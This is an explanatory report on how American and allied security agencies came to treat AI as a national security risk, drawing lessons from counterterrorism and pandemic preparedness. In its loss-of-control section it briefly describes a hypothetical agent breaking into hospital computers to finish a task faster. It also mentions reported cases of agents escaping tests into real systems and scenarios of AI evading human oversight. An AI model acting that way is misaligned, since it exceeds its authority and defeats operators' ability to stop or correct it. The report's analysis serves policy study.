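# How the National Security Community Took Up AI Risk, and What Counterterrorism and Pandemic Preparedness Can Teach It

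## Terrorism, pandemics and AI as national security problems

The national security community consists of the officials, officers, analysts and advisers who work in or for a country's defence, intelligence and homeland security bodies. In the United States it includes the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other intelligence agencies, the parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that pursue spies and terrorists, the Department of Homeland Security, and the staff of the National Security Council, the White House forum for foreign and defence policy. For most of the twentieth century the community dealt mainly with other states and their weapons. It has since taken on terrorism, infectious disease and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

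A government takes up a risk in three steps: analysts include it in formal assessments, the government puts a person or an office in charge of it, and legislators vote money and legal powers to address it. In Washington, the most formal assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies. The three steps do not always come in that order, and a risk can appear in assessments for years while nobody does much about it.

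### Terrorism

Terrorism was in that position in the 1990s. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, describes a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995 that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States. A month earlier, President Bill Clinton had signed a directive that treated terrorism as a national security concern as well as a police matter, according to a commission staff statement published by Scoop. But terrorism remained a lower priority than other threats. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, and in the commission's judgement the government never made the effort it would have made against an enemy "of the first, second, or even third rank". The effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger. The CIA's counterterrorism centre opened a branch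 for strategic assessment in July 2001, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

The attacks the next day killed 2,977 people. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission wrote that countering terrorism was "beyond any doubt, the top national security priority". CSIS's testimony to Congress, *25 Years After 9/11*, repeated that line.

The US government took two attempts to put someone in charge of homeland security. President George W. Bush created a homeland security office inside the White House in October 2001. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Tom Ridge, who led the office, had no authority over the budgets of the agencies he was meant to coordinate, and critics in Congress complained that those agencies were resisting him. Congress then passed the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and on 1 March 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies, according to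 DHS (2023). Administration officials called it the most sweeping change to the government since 1947, when President Truman merged the War and Navy departments.

The government also reorganized intelligence. Before 2003 the CIA and the FBI each sent the president their own view of the terrorist threat, which left the White House to reconcile them, according to the National Counterterrorism Center's *History*. A small Terrorist Threat Integration Center, with about three dozen staff on loan from other agencies, opened in May 2003 to do that work. In August 2004 Bush folded it into a new National Counterterrorism Center, and in December Congress established the centre in law. The same law created the Director of National Intelligence. Until then the head of the CIA had also managed all the other intelligence agencies and briefed the president.

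These bodies got less power than their titles suggest, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) sets out the limits. The counterterrorism centre analyses all the government's intelligence on terrorism except what is purely domestic, and it can assign roles to other agencies, but by law it "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations". Ten years after the attacks, the commission's two chairmen still found the Director's control over budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous". But new guidelines in 2012 widened the centre's ability to obtain, keep and search data in federal databases, and the committee still regards how to balance this with Americans' privacy as an open question.

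The committee still judges the centre effective and points out that successful disruptions often stay secret. That is a fair point, but the secrecy also makes the judgement hard for outsiders to check.

A national security problem can also drop in priority. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, writes in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared* that the 2022 National Security Strategy listed countering terrorism seventh among its global priorities, while the 2025 edition left it off the equivalent list and mentioned terrorism once, in passing. This happened even though the department, the centre and the Director were all still in place.

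### Disease

Disease became a national security problem through concern about biological weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the cult had also tried to use anthrax, and officials in Washington connected the attack to the threat of biological weapons. *Anatomy of a Crisis* describes how, after that attack and the Oklahoma City bombing the same year, the US government added a terrorism annex to its disaster plan that set out which federal bodies would respond to chemical, biological or radiological attacks.

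*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) draws on government documents and interviews with nine people who took part in the policy debates of the time. Wright found that few people in Washington linked terrorists with biological weapons when the Cold War ended, but that the link had become conventional wisdom by the time Clinton left office. Officials in his administration had disputed it, and in her account nobody ever resolved the dispute. Her history shows that the threat became a higher priority even though there had been few actual attacks. It does not show that the threat was unreal, and she says she did not set out to appraise the policy as a whole.

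Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pressed for a stockpile of medicines for civilians (Sharfstein and Lurie 2023, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*). Meanwhile, national security assessments began to treat natural disease as a threat in its own right. *Dimensions of Health Security* notes that the 1999 National Security Strategy was the first to say that health problems could compromise national security. In January 2000 the National Intelligence Council issued an estimate on infectious disease, *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications*, and the United Nations Security Council held a session solely on HIV/AIDS in Africa.

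Exercises brought the subject to senior people. In June 2001 three research organisations staged Dark Winter, which simulated a series of National Security Council meetings after terrorists secretly released smallpox in three American cities. In testimony to Congress soon afterwards, held by NTI, a witness called the scenario a worst case but thought it had exposed real vulnerabilities.

That autumn, somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail. The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax and 5 deaths (Hughes and Gerberding, *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, 2002). Within months, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously and appropriated billions of dollars for stockpiles, hospitals and state health departments. Preparedness drills centred on smallpox or a large anthrax attack, and police and military personnel sometimes led them. In 2003 an outbreak of severe acute respiratory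 syndrome (SARS) showed that natural disease was a serious threat too. Congress still passed the BioShield Act the following year and directed its billions of dollars at the agents that the Department of Homeland Security had listed as terrorist threats. Sharfstein and Lurie describe health departments with a closet full of new emergency equipment while the budgets of their other divisions shrank year after year.

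Bird flu widened the national security remit to include natural disease. By November 2005 the H5N1 strain had infected 121 people in four countries and killed 62 of them, according to the *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza* (2005) from the Homeland Security Council, a White House body that dealt with domestic security. The strategy committed the government to use "all instruments of national power" against a naturally occurring virus. The special assistant to the president for biological defence policy briefed reporters on the plan, Time reported. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress appropriated $3.8 billion that December, and a plan of May 2006 listed more than 300 actions, according to the White House's *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza* (2006). Later that year, about eleven years after the Tokyo attack, Congress founded an agency to develop medical countermeasures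 against both natural and man-made threats.

The way pandemics became a national security concern may have had lasting effects. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, compared the American and South Korean rules that let governments use unlicensed medical products in an emergency. The United States wrote its rules after the anthrax letters, to get drugs and vaccines to people after an attack. South Korea wrote its rules after a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), to find and contain cases. Both countries authorised COVID-19 test kits on 4 February 2020. South Korea was soon testing on a massive scale and the United States was not, though the United States moved faster on new vaccines. Kim attributes the contrast to the different origins of the two systems. The comparison covers only two countries, and Sharfstein and Lurie point to a more immediate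 cause of the American trouble with testing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's failure to develop a working test quickly. Still, it is plausible that a government that first encounters a hazard as an attack will buy tools suited to responding to attacks.

Disease has also lost standing as a national security problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress gave a biosecurity mission to an intelligence centre that tracked weapons of mass destruction. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence sharply reduced that centre and moved its functions elsewhere, arguing that global health "falls well outside" the office's core mission. A year later, the House committee accepted that the centre may have been redundant but still wanted the agencies to be well placed to collect intelligence on biological threats.

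### Artificial intelligence

AI came to the national security community's attention because of the technology itself, rather than an attack or outbreak on the scale of these cases. The technology needs some explanation.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company builds one by adjusting billions of numbers in a program until it can predict enormous quantities of text, computer code and other data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Because developers do not program the resulting skills directly, they cannot fully explain why a model does what it does or be sure in advance what it will be able to do. The skills are also dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that can help a bank find and fix flaws in its software can also help a thief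 find them.

An agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. A user gives it a goal, and it works through the steps without a person approving each one. The worry with a chatbot is mostly about what people learn from it, but an agent can itself send messages, run programs and change files.

AI poses two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse occurs when a person or state deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. If a criminal told it to, that is misuse. If its operator asked for public health statistics and it broke in because that was the quickest way to get them, it acted outside its instructions. Whether this is loss of control depends on whether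 the operator can promptly stop it and put things right. Both can also happen together, as when a criminal uses an agent for an attack and then cannot stop it.

The distinction matters to security agencies because most of their methods assume an adversary. They can watch a suspect, intercept his messages, cut off his money or deter him with the threat of punishment. When an AI agent goes wrong while doing a harmless task, there is no suspect. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published by the policy researcher Akash Wasil in the Georgetown Security Studies Review in about 2024, argued that American policy had a gap here. Wasil observed that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, gave various agencies work on AI threats but left unclear which, if any, was responsible for loss of control.

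Wasil's model for filling the gap was pandemic preparedness, with its drills, advance plans and office close to the president. Academic writers on global catastrophes had grouped AI with pandemics for years before Wasil, but the idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The release's list of notable signatories includes company heads, professors and a former president of Estonia,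 but no serving defence or intelligence official.

An open letter a few weeks earlier had called for a six-month pause in AI development, but the statement asked for nothing so specific. Some critics replied that society should first deal with existing harms, such as biased systems, TechTarget reported. The statement was deliberately brief. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

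Brevity also left the comparison vague. Pandemics might be there only to indicate scale, or also because AI could cause them. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told a broadcaster that one path to disaster was using AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, as reported by Bova in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. In the press release, Hendrycks said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. He may be right about the public, but the government had had a pandemic strategy since 2006, with money and 300 assigned actions behind it, so an early start does not guarantee that institutions will work well.

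Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University has since made the comparison with terrorism before the House committee. He said AI presents a challenge similar to the one the 9/11 Commission called a failure of imagination, because the technology is moving faster than government institutions. He added that AI poses a difficulty of its own because private companies hold the most important information about it.

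Officials, advisers and their critics now hold four main views of AI as a security problem. Some see a contest with rival states, in which the chief danger is falling behind. Others see a weapon for terrorists, and others a hazard like a pandemic, which can do mass harm with or without an attacker. Critics think the threat is inflated. The four groups disagree about whether AI makes mass-casualty terrorism more likely, whether AI systems can cause harm without an attacker, whether governments can contain AI the way they contain pathogens and weapons materials, and whether governments act on warnings before a disaster.

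## How defence and intelligence bodies have described AI risk

American intelligence agencies publish their view of AI in the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report they must by law give Congress each year. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with all the agencies, so it tends to contain what they can agree on. The assessment deals mainly with threats in the coming year and uses words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how confident the agencies are. They offer policymakers further information in classified briefings.

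### The American threat assessments, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment, presented by Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, covered AI in a short section on technology, alongside biotechnology and supercomputers. The same chapter also covered migration, drug trafficking and terrorism. The assessment warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes", but it was vague about what those outcomes might be. It said new combinations of technology could produce "asymmetric threats", meaning ways for a weak opponent to hurt a strong one, but called the possible consequences of combining machine learning with big data and fast computers "broad yet unidentified".

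The U.S. *2024 intelligence community annual threat assessment* was more specific. The agencies wrote that AI was moving "into its industrial age", with unintended consequences including deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio and video), AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They expected governments to use generative AI to harass critics living abroad. They also wrote that Russia was developing deepfakes that could fool experts.

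One sentence in that year's edition became milder and no longer mentioned preventing dangerous outcomes. Taylor (2024), reporting for the American Institute of Physics, quoted the agencies as saying that the speed of AI and biotechnology made it "challenging" to shape norms on "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics". The change is weak evidence that the agencies had become less worried, since the same edition raised the possibility of new chemical weapons, and Taylor also reported their concern that these technologies could widen access to weapons of mass destruction.

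The 2024 report did not extend that concern to terrorists. It said they remained interested in chemical, biological and radioactive attacks and were sharing instructions "of varied credibility" online, but it did not connect this with AI. At the accompanying hearing, the CIA director, William Burns, told senators that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make propaganda videos meant to inspire lone attackers, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

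The Office of the Director of National Intelligence arranged its 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* by perpetrator, starting with criminals and terrorists and moving on to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI had no section of its own and was discussed most fully in the chapter on China. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They thought its military probably planned to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and support networks that carry out attacks. It is sensible for an intelligence agency to track these things, but a report arranged by perpetrator has no obvious place for hazards that no one causes deliberately.

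The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) again gave AI a section of about a page, in a technology chapter that also covers quantum computing. The agencies called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". Much of the section is about that competition, including the advantage of moving first, the importance of making advanced chips at home, and China's success in getting AI into wide use. The agencies also reported that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and considered this a significant shift in how wars are fought.

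Two sentences in the section are about loss of control. The agencies wrote in one that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and in the other that military and intelligence uses of AI carried risks from "AI autonomy", which careful engineering should reduce before the systems were widely used. They did not say how likely a failure was, what it would look like or which agency would deal with it.

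The 2026 report also does not mention AI in its sections on terrorism, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, where a reader might expect it. In the terrorism section, the agencies judged that the most likely attacker inside the United States was a lone offender already living there, and they described how extremist groups use social media to reach such people. In the weapons section, they warned that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats or to the accidental release of a pathogen, so they accept that a biological accident can be a national security matter.

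Tulsi Gabbard, who had succeeded Haines, used stronger language than the written report when she presented it to the Senate on 18 March 2026. She said humans must remain in control of how people use AI and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She also said AI would probably accelerate cyber attacks, a link missing from the report's cyber section. Her example was an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions by threatening them over stolen data. Gabbard attributed it only to "cyber actors", though Defense One described it as run by China. She told the senators that she was giving the agencies' assessment and not her own opinions, so the stronger language has some official standing.

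Defense One also compared the 2026 edition with the previous two and found that AI disinformation and election interference, a main topic at the 2024 hearing, had almost vanished. Nothing suggests that the problem had gone away. The day before Gabbard testified, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". But the Trump administration had spent the previous year closing down American work against disinformation, and Gabbard told the senators that the assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. The assessments therefore reflect the government's priorities as well as the agencies' views.

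### Allied agencies and other governments

The bluntest official warning came from the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who issued a joint call to action on 22 June 2026. The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency, said frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

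They had in mind the race between attackers trying to exploit a newly discovered software flaw and owners trying to install a fix, known as a patch. AI shortens the time attackers need and lets less skilled people carry out attacks.

The signatories addressed company boards and executives as well as technical staff. They asked leaders to treat cyber risk as a core business risk and to give their security chiefs authority and money. The practical advice had five parts:

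- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
- install patches faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check those permissions regularly
- rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour on a network. They wrote that the five actions "are not new, but are now urgent". An old remedy can suit a problem that has become faster and easier to cause, so some critics seem too quick to conclude from this that the agencies see nothing new in the threat itself. However, the statement covers only dangers from "malicious actors" and "adversaries", and it has no advice about an AI system that does damage without such an actor.

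In a public speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said the service needed to think about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight and control. He added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. He was urging preparation, and did not claim that MI5 had found such a system. This is notable because MI5 was built to catch spies and terrorists, and a threat of this kind has no human adversary.

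Canadian officials have gone furthest in thinking through extreme cases, though in a setting that committed their government to nothing. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people came, among them security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They worked through five pictures of the world in 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe:

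- AI stalls at about its current level, and misuse is the main worry.
- AI becomes much more capable and users can mostly control it, but societies hand over so many decisions that people gradually lose their say.
- Two or more rivals have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at most or all mental tasks. They can control it, and the danger is a very fast war.
- One actor alone has a superintelligence it can control, and the danger is global tyranny.
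- Nobody can control the superintelligence, and it threatens humanity's existence.

The organisers chose the five to bring out neglected risks and asked readers to consider what would follow if they came true. They did not estimate how likely any of them was. Cass-Beggs and da Mota nonetheless recommended that governments prepare for superintelligence within five years, and that no one anywhere develop it until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. These opinions are their own, and they note that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of everyone who took part. The workshop does show that officials at the centre of a Five Eyes government thought uncontrollable AI worth spending a day on in early 2025, a year before the American assessment included its sentence about keeping control of machines.

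China's government also called for AI to remain under human control at all times in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative urged countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It also objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI development, an obvious reference to American restrictions on chip exports. ODNI wrote in 2025 that China was using such initiatives to build international support for its own vision of AI governance. ODNI may well be right, which is a reason for caution in treating the document as evidence of what Chinese security officials privately fear. Still, the two governments' public language on human control is more similar than their rivalry might suggest.

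### A survey of American practitioners

Official documents show what institutions are willing to publish. To find out what individuals think, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In October 2025 the non-profit had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

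The institute sent 350 invitations, mostly through its professional networks, and asked participants to suggest others. 111 people, all based in the United States, completed the questionnaire, 16 in an interview. The questionnaire took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents received $150. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked in the Department of Defense, about a third in the State Department, about a third in the Executive Office of the President, and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They included retired generals and former officials at under secretary level.

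When asked for the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse and 51% included automated disinformation. Flaws in the security of AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied for third with 39% each.

The 72% figure shows that most respondents put a human attacker near the top of the list, but it doesn't show whether they had a state or a terrorist group in mind. The survey's examples of adversarial misuse were AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, which could belong to either. Someone worried about the Chinese military and someone worried about a cult with a laboratory would both choose that answer.

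Respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. Their median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses humans in every field was 2038, though 20 respondents said that would never happen.

In the best-known results, the median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, so the median does not represent a shared view. Some of the spread may come from the question's wording. "Outside human control" could describe an agent that escapes its restrictions for an afternoon or a permanent loss of control over society, so people with the same expectations could give very different numbers.

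Respondents gave lower probabilities for catastrophe. When asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% said at least 10%, and most gave a lower figure. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents evidently think AI could escape control without killing millions of people.

The survey then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too unsure to name a figure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk and found that 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

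In a foreword to the report, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, describe this group as a majority of respondents. It is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. The 61% includes 45% whose estimate of the risk fell in a higher band than their limit. For the other 16%, the two fell in the same band, so the estimate could have been slightly above or below the limit. So about 25 people clearly thought the risk was higher than they would accept. That is still a striking number of experienced officials and advisers, but it is far from most of the national security community.

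Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. A smaller group of 42, mostly cyber security specialists, answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None were highly confident that they could, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

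Respondents agreed much more about nuclear weapons, with 96% wanting humans to make any decision to use them. On policy in general, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Respondents thought the biggest gap in the country's defences against AI threats was the speed of its response, which 59% named. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. But another complained that leaders had focused too much on risk, and several thought human-level AI was a marketing idea of little use to policy.

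These results may not apply to the wider national security community, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruiting people they could reach rather than drawing names at random. They acknowledge that it probably includes too many people who already think AI is important. In the survey, 85% of respondents said they worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, which is very unlikely to be true of defence and intelligence staff in general. About two thirds of the invitations also led to no completed survey, and people with no strong opinion about AI had less reason to spend 50 minutes on it.

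Most of this would push estimates of risk upwards, although specialists in a technology can also be enthusiastic about it. The questionnaire may also have affected the answers: everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top, and people in interviews may have given answers they thought more respectable. The funder's views are a reason to read the questions closely, but there is no sign that the funder altered the results, and the institute says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

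### Why the practitioners sound more worried

The agencies have never published a probability that humans will lose control of AI, while the median survey respondent put it at one in three. Part of the difference is that the threat assessments concentrate on the next year, while the survey asked about ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a 33% chance over a decade would be about 4% a year. Most respondents did not expect human-level AI until the 2030s, so they may well have thought the risk for the coming year was lower still. An analyst who agreed with them could still see no reason to put loss of control near the top of a one-year report.

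But the agencies do sometimes look further ahead. In the 2026 edition, they projected how many missiles would be able to reach the United States in 2035. They also described the damage a code-breaking quantum computer would do, while noting that no country had built one. A threat can therefore get a few paragraphs before it is imminent or even exists. The one-year focus can explain why the agencies gave no high probability, but not why they described AI risk so briefly.

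Selection probably explains another large part of the gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their respondents as "the very people who write threat assessments", but only about 20 of the 111 had worked in an intelligence agency, and some of those may never have drafted an assessment. The survey mostly compares intelligence analysts with policy and defence specialists who follow AI closely. If the institute asked a random sample of serving analysts the same questions, the gap might shrink a great deal.

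Institutional caution only partly explains why official bodies hedge about AI. The National Interest (2026) gave the 2026 assessment good marks overall but complained that it hedged on the most pressing threats, including current cyber operations and a crisis over Taiwan, so the caution is not limited to AI. But the Five Eyes agencies are institutions too, and they said "months". They were warning about a danger they deal with every day, to an audience that could act on the warning, and they had a list of things for it to do. Nobody has an equivalent list for loss of control, and an official body may find it easier to sound urgent when it can also say what to do.

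Politics can explain some of what the agencies leave out. Disinformation is the clearest case, since it almost disappeared from the 2026 assessment even though half of the survey's respondents ranked it among the top three threats. The government also wants to adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and a presidential directive in June told the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster. Agencies might hesitate to emphasise the dangers of a technology the president wants them to use. However, the 2023 and 2024 assessments, written under a different president, covered loss of control no more fully, so politics cannot be the main reason for the omissions.

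The survey also came a little later than the assessment, which included information only up to 14 March 2026. While the survey was running, Anthropic released a new frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of that summer's publicised cases of AI agents breaking out of their tests and into real systems, so the respondents' worries about control were not a reaction to those disclosures.

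Confidentiality may also matter. Survey respondents were promised it, and participants in the Canadian workshop could use what they heard but not say who had said it. Officials in both settings discussed outcomes that their governments' published documents barely mention. McCallum's speech shows that a serving head of a security service can raise the subject under his own name, but he is only one example, and he chose his words carefully. The survey would have been more useful here if it had separated the answers of serving officials from those of former officials, who have less to lose by speaking freely.

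These explanations account for the numbers better than the lack of links between AI and other threats. Gabbard told senators that AI would probably accelerate cyber attacks, but the cyber section of the report her office released that day did not mention it. The agencies clearly knew about the connection. The most likely reason they left it out is the way they divide up the work, with AI under technology and attacks under the people who carry them out.

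## What governments have set up in response

The first American office assigned to look for dangerous abilities in AI models was in the Commerce Department, outside the defence and intelligence agencies. Over the next three years the work moved closer to those agencies and the White House, but the government gained hardly any power to make companies cooperate.

### The first institutions, 2023 and 2024

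The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that writes technical standards but is not a regulator. Britain opened its own AI Safety Institute the same month. Both were set up to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but neither could require a company to hand one over. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the American institute test their new models before and after release.

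The only compulsory measure of the period was in Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government when they were training a model above a certain size and share the results of their own safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that three days later he told senior officials to end the Biden administration's other measures to regulate advanced models. Trump's 2026 directives did not restore the reporting requirement.

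A standards laboratory is poorly placed to judge weapons risks, because whether a model's answer about nuclear materials reveals anything sensitive depends on secret facts. So in November 2024 the institute set up an interagency task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The members could share specialists and test methods, but they had no more power over companies than the institute did.

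A month earlier, Biden had signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). Its official title, given with AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists three aims, which are American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of the technology. Biden made the institute the industry's main contact for testing and told it to try to examine at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could act on its own. He gave classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, and nuclear testing to the Department of Energy. A companion framework listed things agencies must never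 do with AI, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

NSM-25 treated loss of control as something to test for, even though the public threat assessments of the time barely mentioned it. But the testing depended on companies' consent, and Biden left office three months after he signed the memorandum.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Most of its technical work continued, including research on loss of control, so the main effect of the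 new name was to show other ministries and Washington what the institute would not work on.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet he kept the centre as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, and told it to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also asked it to assess foreign models, including for backdoors that a rival state could use. The change matched the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described AI as a race with China.

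CAISI later regained some of its predecessor's role. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give the centre access to frontier models before release, according to EY, a consultancy. By the autumn the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre may also have lost some independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that relies on unnamed sources, reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Closer contact could get a worrying test result to the president faster, but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish a result that embarrasses him. The centre has no legal powers, so it depends heavily on people believing its results.

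### The Pentagon's committee and its dispute with Anthropic

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The committee must look beyond today's systems to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. It must propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems, and monitor what rivals are doing. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and will close at the end of that year.

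The committee advises one department and has no power to approve or ban models or to control what companies build. Still, Congress required by law the kind of thinking that Canadian officials had tried in a one-day workshop, and assigned it to people who run the department.

In contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model, Claude, which the department already used, to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of American citizens. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. The designation meant, in Klare's words, "essentially barring it from federal contracts". By September the dispute was in federal court, and many agencies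 were still using Claude in some way.

Hegseth's argument was serious, because elected governments and the law decide how armed forces fight, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during an operation. But a company that knows where its model fails also has good reason to say where nobody should rely on it. Officials' later directives settled the question of control in the government's favour but did much less to address concerns about reliability.

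### How Mythos changed policy

In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed that another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding flaws in existing code. Both attackers and defenders could use it, so Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access. According to Klare, experts soon saw that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would shortly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, wrote that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope".

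If that was right, restricting access to one model could only give defenders more time. It made sense to use that time to find and repair flaws in American systems before attackers had equally good tools, and most of the administration's next order was about doing so. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also attributes the change of approach to Mythos, and adds that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber made officials more worried.

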